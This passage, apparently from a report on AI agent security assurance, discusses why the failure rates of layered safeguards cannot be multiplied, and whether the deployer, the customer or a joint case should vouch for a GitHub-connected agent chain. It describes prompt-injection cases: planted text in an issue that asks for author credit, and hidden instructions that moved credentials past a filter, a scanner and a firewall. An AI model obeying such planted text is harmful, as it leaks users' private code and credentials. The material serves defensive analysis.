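That is one leak every ten years on average. If one in ten issues were hostile, perhaps because someone was targeting the firm, the average would be ten leaks a year. The firm can count how many issues its agent reads, and benchmarks offer a rough guide to how often attacks succeed. But the public record consists mostly of demonstrations, so nobody can say with much confidence how many issues are hostile. The benchmark success rates may not apply to the firm's own set-up either, since Opus 4.6's results varied widely between environments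 in the figures VentureBeat reported.

### Why safeguards can't simply be multiplied

Customers can multiply the failure rates of several safeguards to get the failure rate of the whole chain only if each rate stays the same after the other safeguards have failed. Suppose that GitHub's filter misses 10% of hostile texts, the model obeys 1%, and the user approves 10% of the harmful requests. Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one successful attack in 10,000 attempts. But if the texts that the model obeys always get past the filter and the user too, the success rate is 1%, which is 100 times higher.

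Safeguards are likely to fail together. The planted text in the Pacman issue was a friendly request to give the author more recognition, plausible enough that it could persuade both a model and a hurried user. Someone who chooses "Always Allow" to avoid interruptions may leave lockdown mode off for the same reason. When Guan attacked GitHub's Copilot agent, one set of hidden instructions got credentials past a filter, a scanner and a firewall.

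Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem with RobotCorp. Their argument depended on four properties being "jointly sufficient", which required that no single failure could defeat all four. They recorded this as an open, high-severity objection. The case also used a target of 1 in 10,000 without showing where the number came from.

OpenAI likewise says that if one layer of protection fails, others can help prevent or limit harm. That is a good reason to have several layers, but to estimate the remaining risk, a customer would need to know how often the layers fail together. The only sound way to find out is to attack the complete chain with all the safeguards on.

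### Who could vouch for the whole chain

The agent deployer is a strong candidate to vouch for the whole chain's security because its software connects the model to the tools and can see the calls in order. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports this with a "downstream principle", under which whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it and passing it on. An agent receives results from tools and recommendations from a model, so under this principle it must reject the bad ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that model providers can't fully anticipate the risks of a particular combination of tools, but that they are better placed to deal with some problems, such as models reproducing sensitive training data.

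In the GitHub chain, Anthropic is both the deployer and the model supplier. Anthropic would have trouble vouching for every customer because it doesn't know which repositories contain client records or what the token covers. The downstream principle doesn't settle the matter either. The customer is downstream of the agent, and *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* accepts that agreed terms can transfer responsibility for safe use to the end user, leaving the provider responsible only for serious bugs. Anthropic took much the same position in its reply to LayerX.

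The customer has information that Anthropic lacks, because it can inspect the token and list the installed extensions. It can also decide that some code should never be accessible to an agent. In the transport robot example, the fleet's operator also makes the final claim about its actual use. But a customer can't see inside the model or GitHub's hosted server, and usually has less expertise than either company. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) says developers often delegate security to end users "who cannot fully assess the risks". RobotCorp's experience supports this, since even a team with specialist help struggled to finish a case.

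The parties could instead build a joint case, in which GitHub argues that the server is secure, Anthropic does the same for the model and application, and the customer does so for its settings. No party would have to vouch for parts it can't see. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) suggests "assurance contracts" that make each party legally accountable for the claims in its own part. A joint case would also make changes easier to follow. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes how people can trace which conclusions relied on a payment provider's old access policy if the provider changes it.

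Somebody still has to check that the parts fit together, and no one does that now. Legal accountability would also reverse the companies' standard terms, under which they accept very little of the loss. *Ethical Assurance* acknowledged that splitting a case into modules was still an open research question even in established safety engineering.

Any of these owners would need help from the others:

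| Owner of the top claim | Test access | Notice of changes | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deployer | GitHub accounts with private and public repositories, and permission to attack them | Changes to GitHub's tools and filter, and to the model if another company supplies it | The planted text and tool calls from customers, and server records from GitHub |
| Customer | Permission to attack its own set-up, including the hosted parts | New model versions, tools and approval defaults | Attacks on other customers with similar set-ups |
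| Joint case | A shared copy of the whole chain | Any change to something another party relies on | One record that combines every party's logs |

The deployer seems best placed to make a security claim about a specific set-up. For example, Anthropic could test Claude Desktop with GitHub's server, with lockdown mode and approvals on and no other extensions, and publish how often private code leaked. The customer would then be responsible for staying within those conditions, which is far easier than testing a model. A joint case would cover more set-ups, but it would require agreements that may not exist between companies whose products are combined only on a customer's computer.

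Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to document their models the way suppliers document certain industrial components in safety manuals, and car and railway parts in similar documents. These state the conditions under which a supplier's claim holds and what the buyer must do. The documents for models would also include known ways the model fails and test results for a particular configuration.

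Tying results to a configuration would make updates harder. Under RobotCorp's plan, the safety claim covered three months, and an agent with a new model version couldn't merge code until the company revalidated it. GitHub and Anthropic have both repeatedly released new versions since Invariant's demonstration in May 2025, so a customer following this rule would often have to suspend its agent or pay for new tests.
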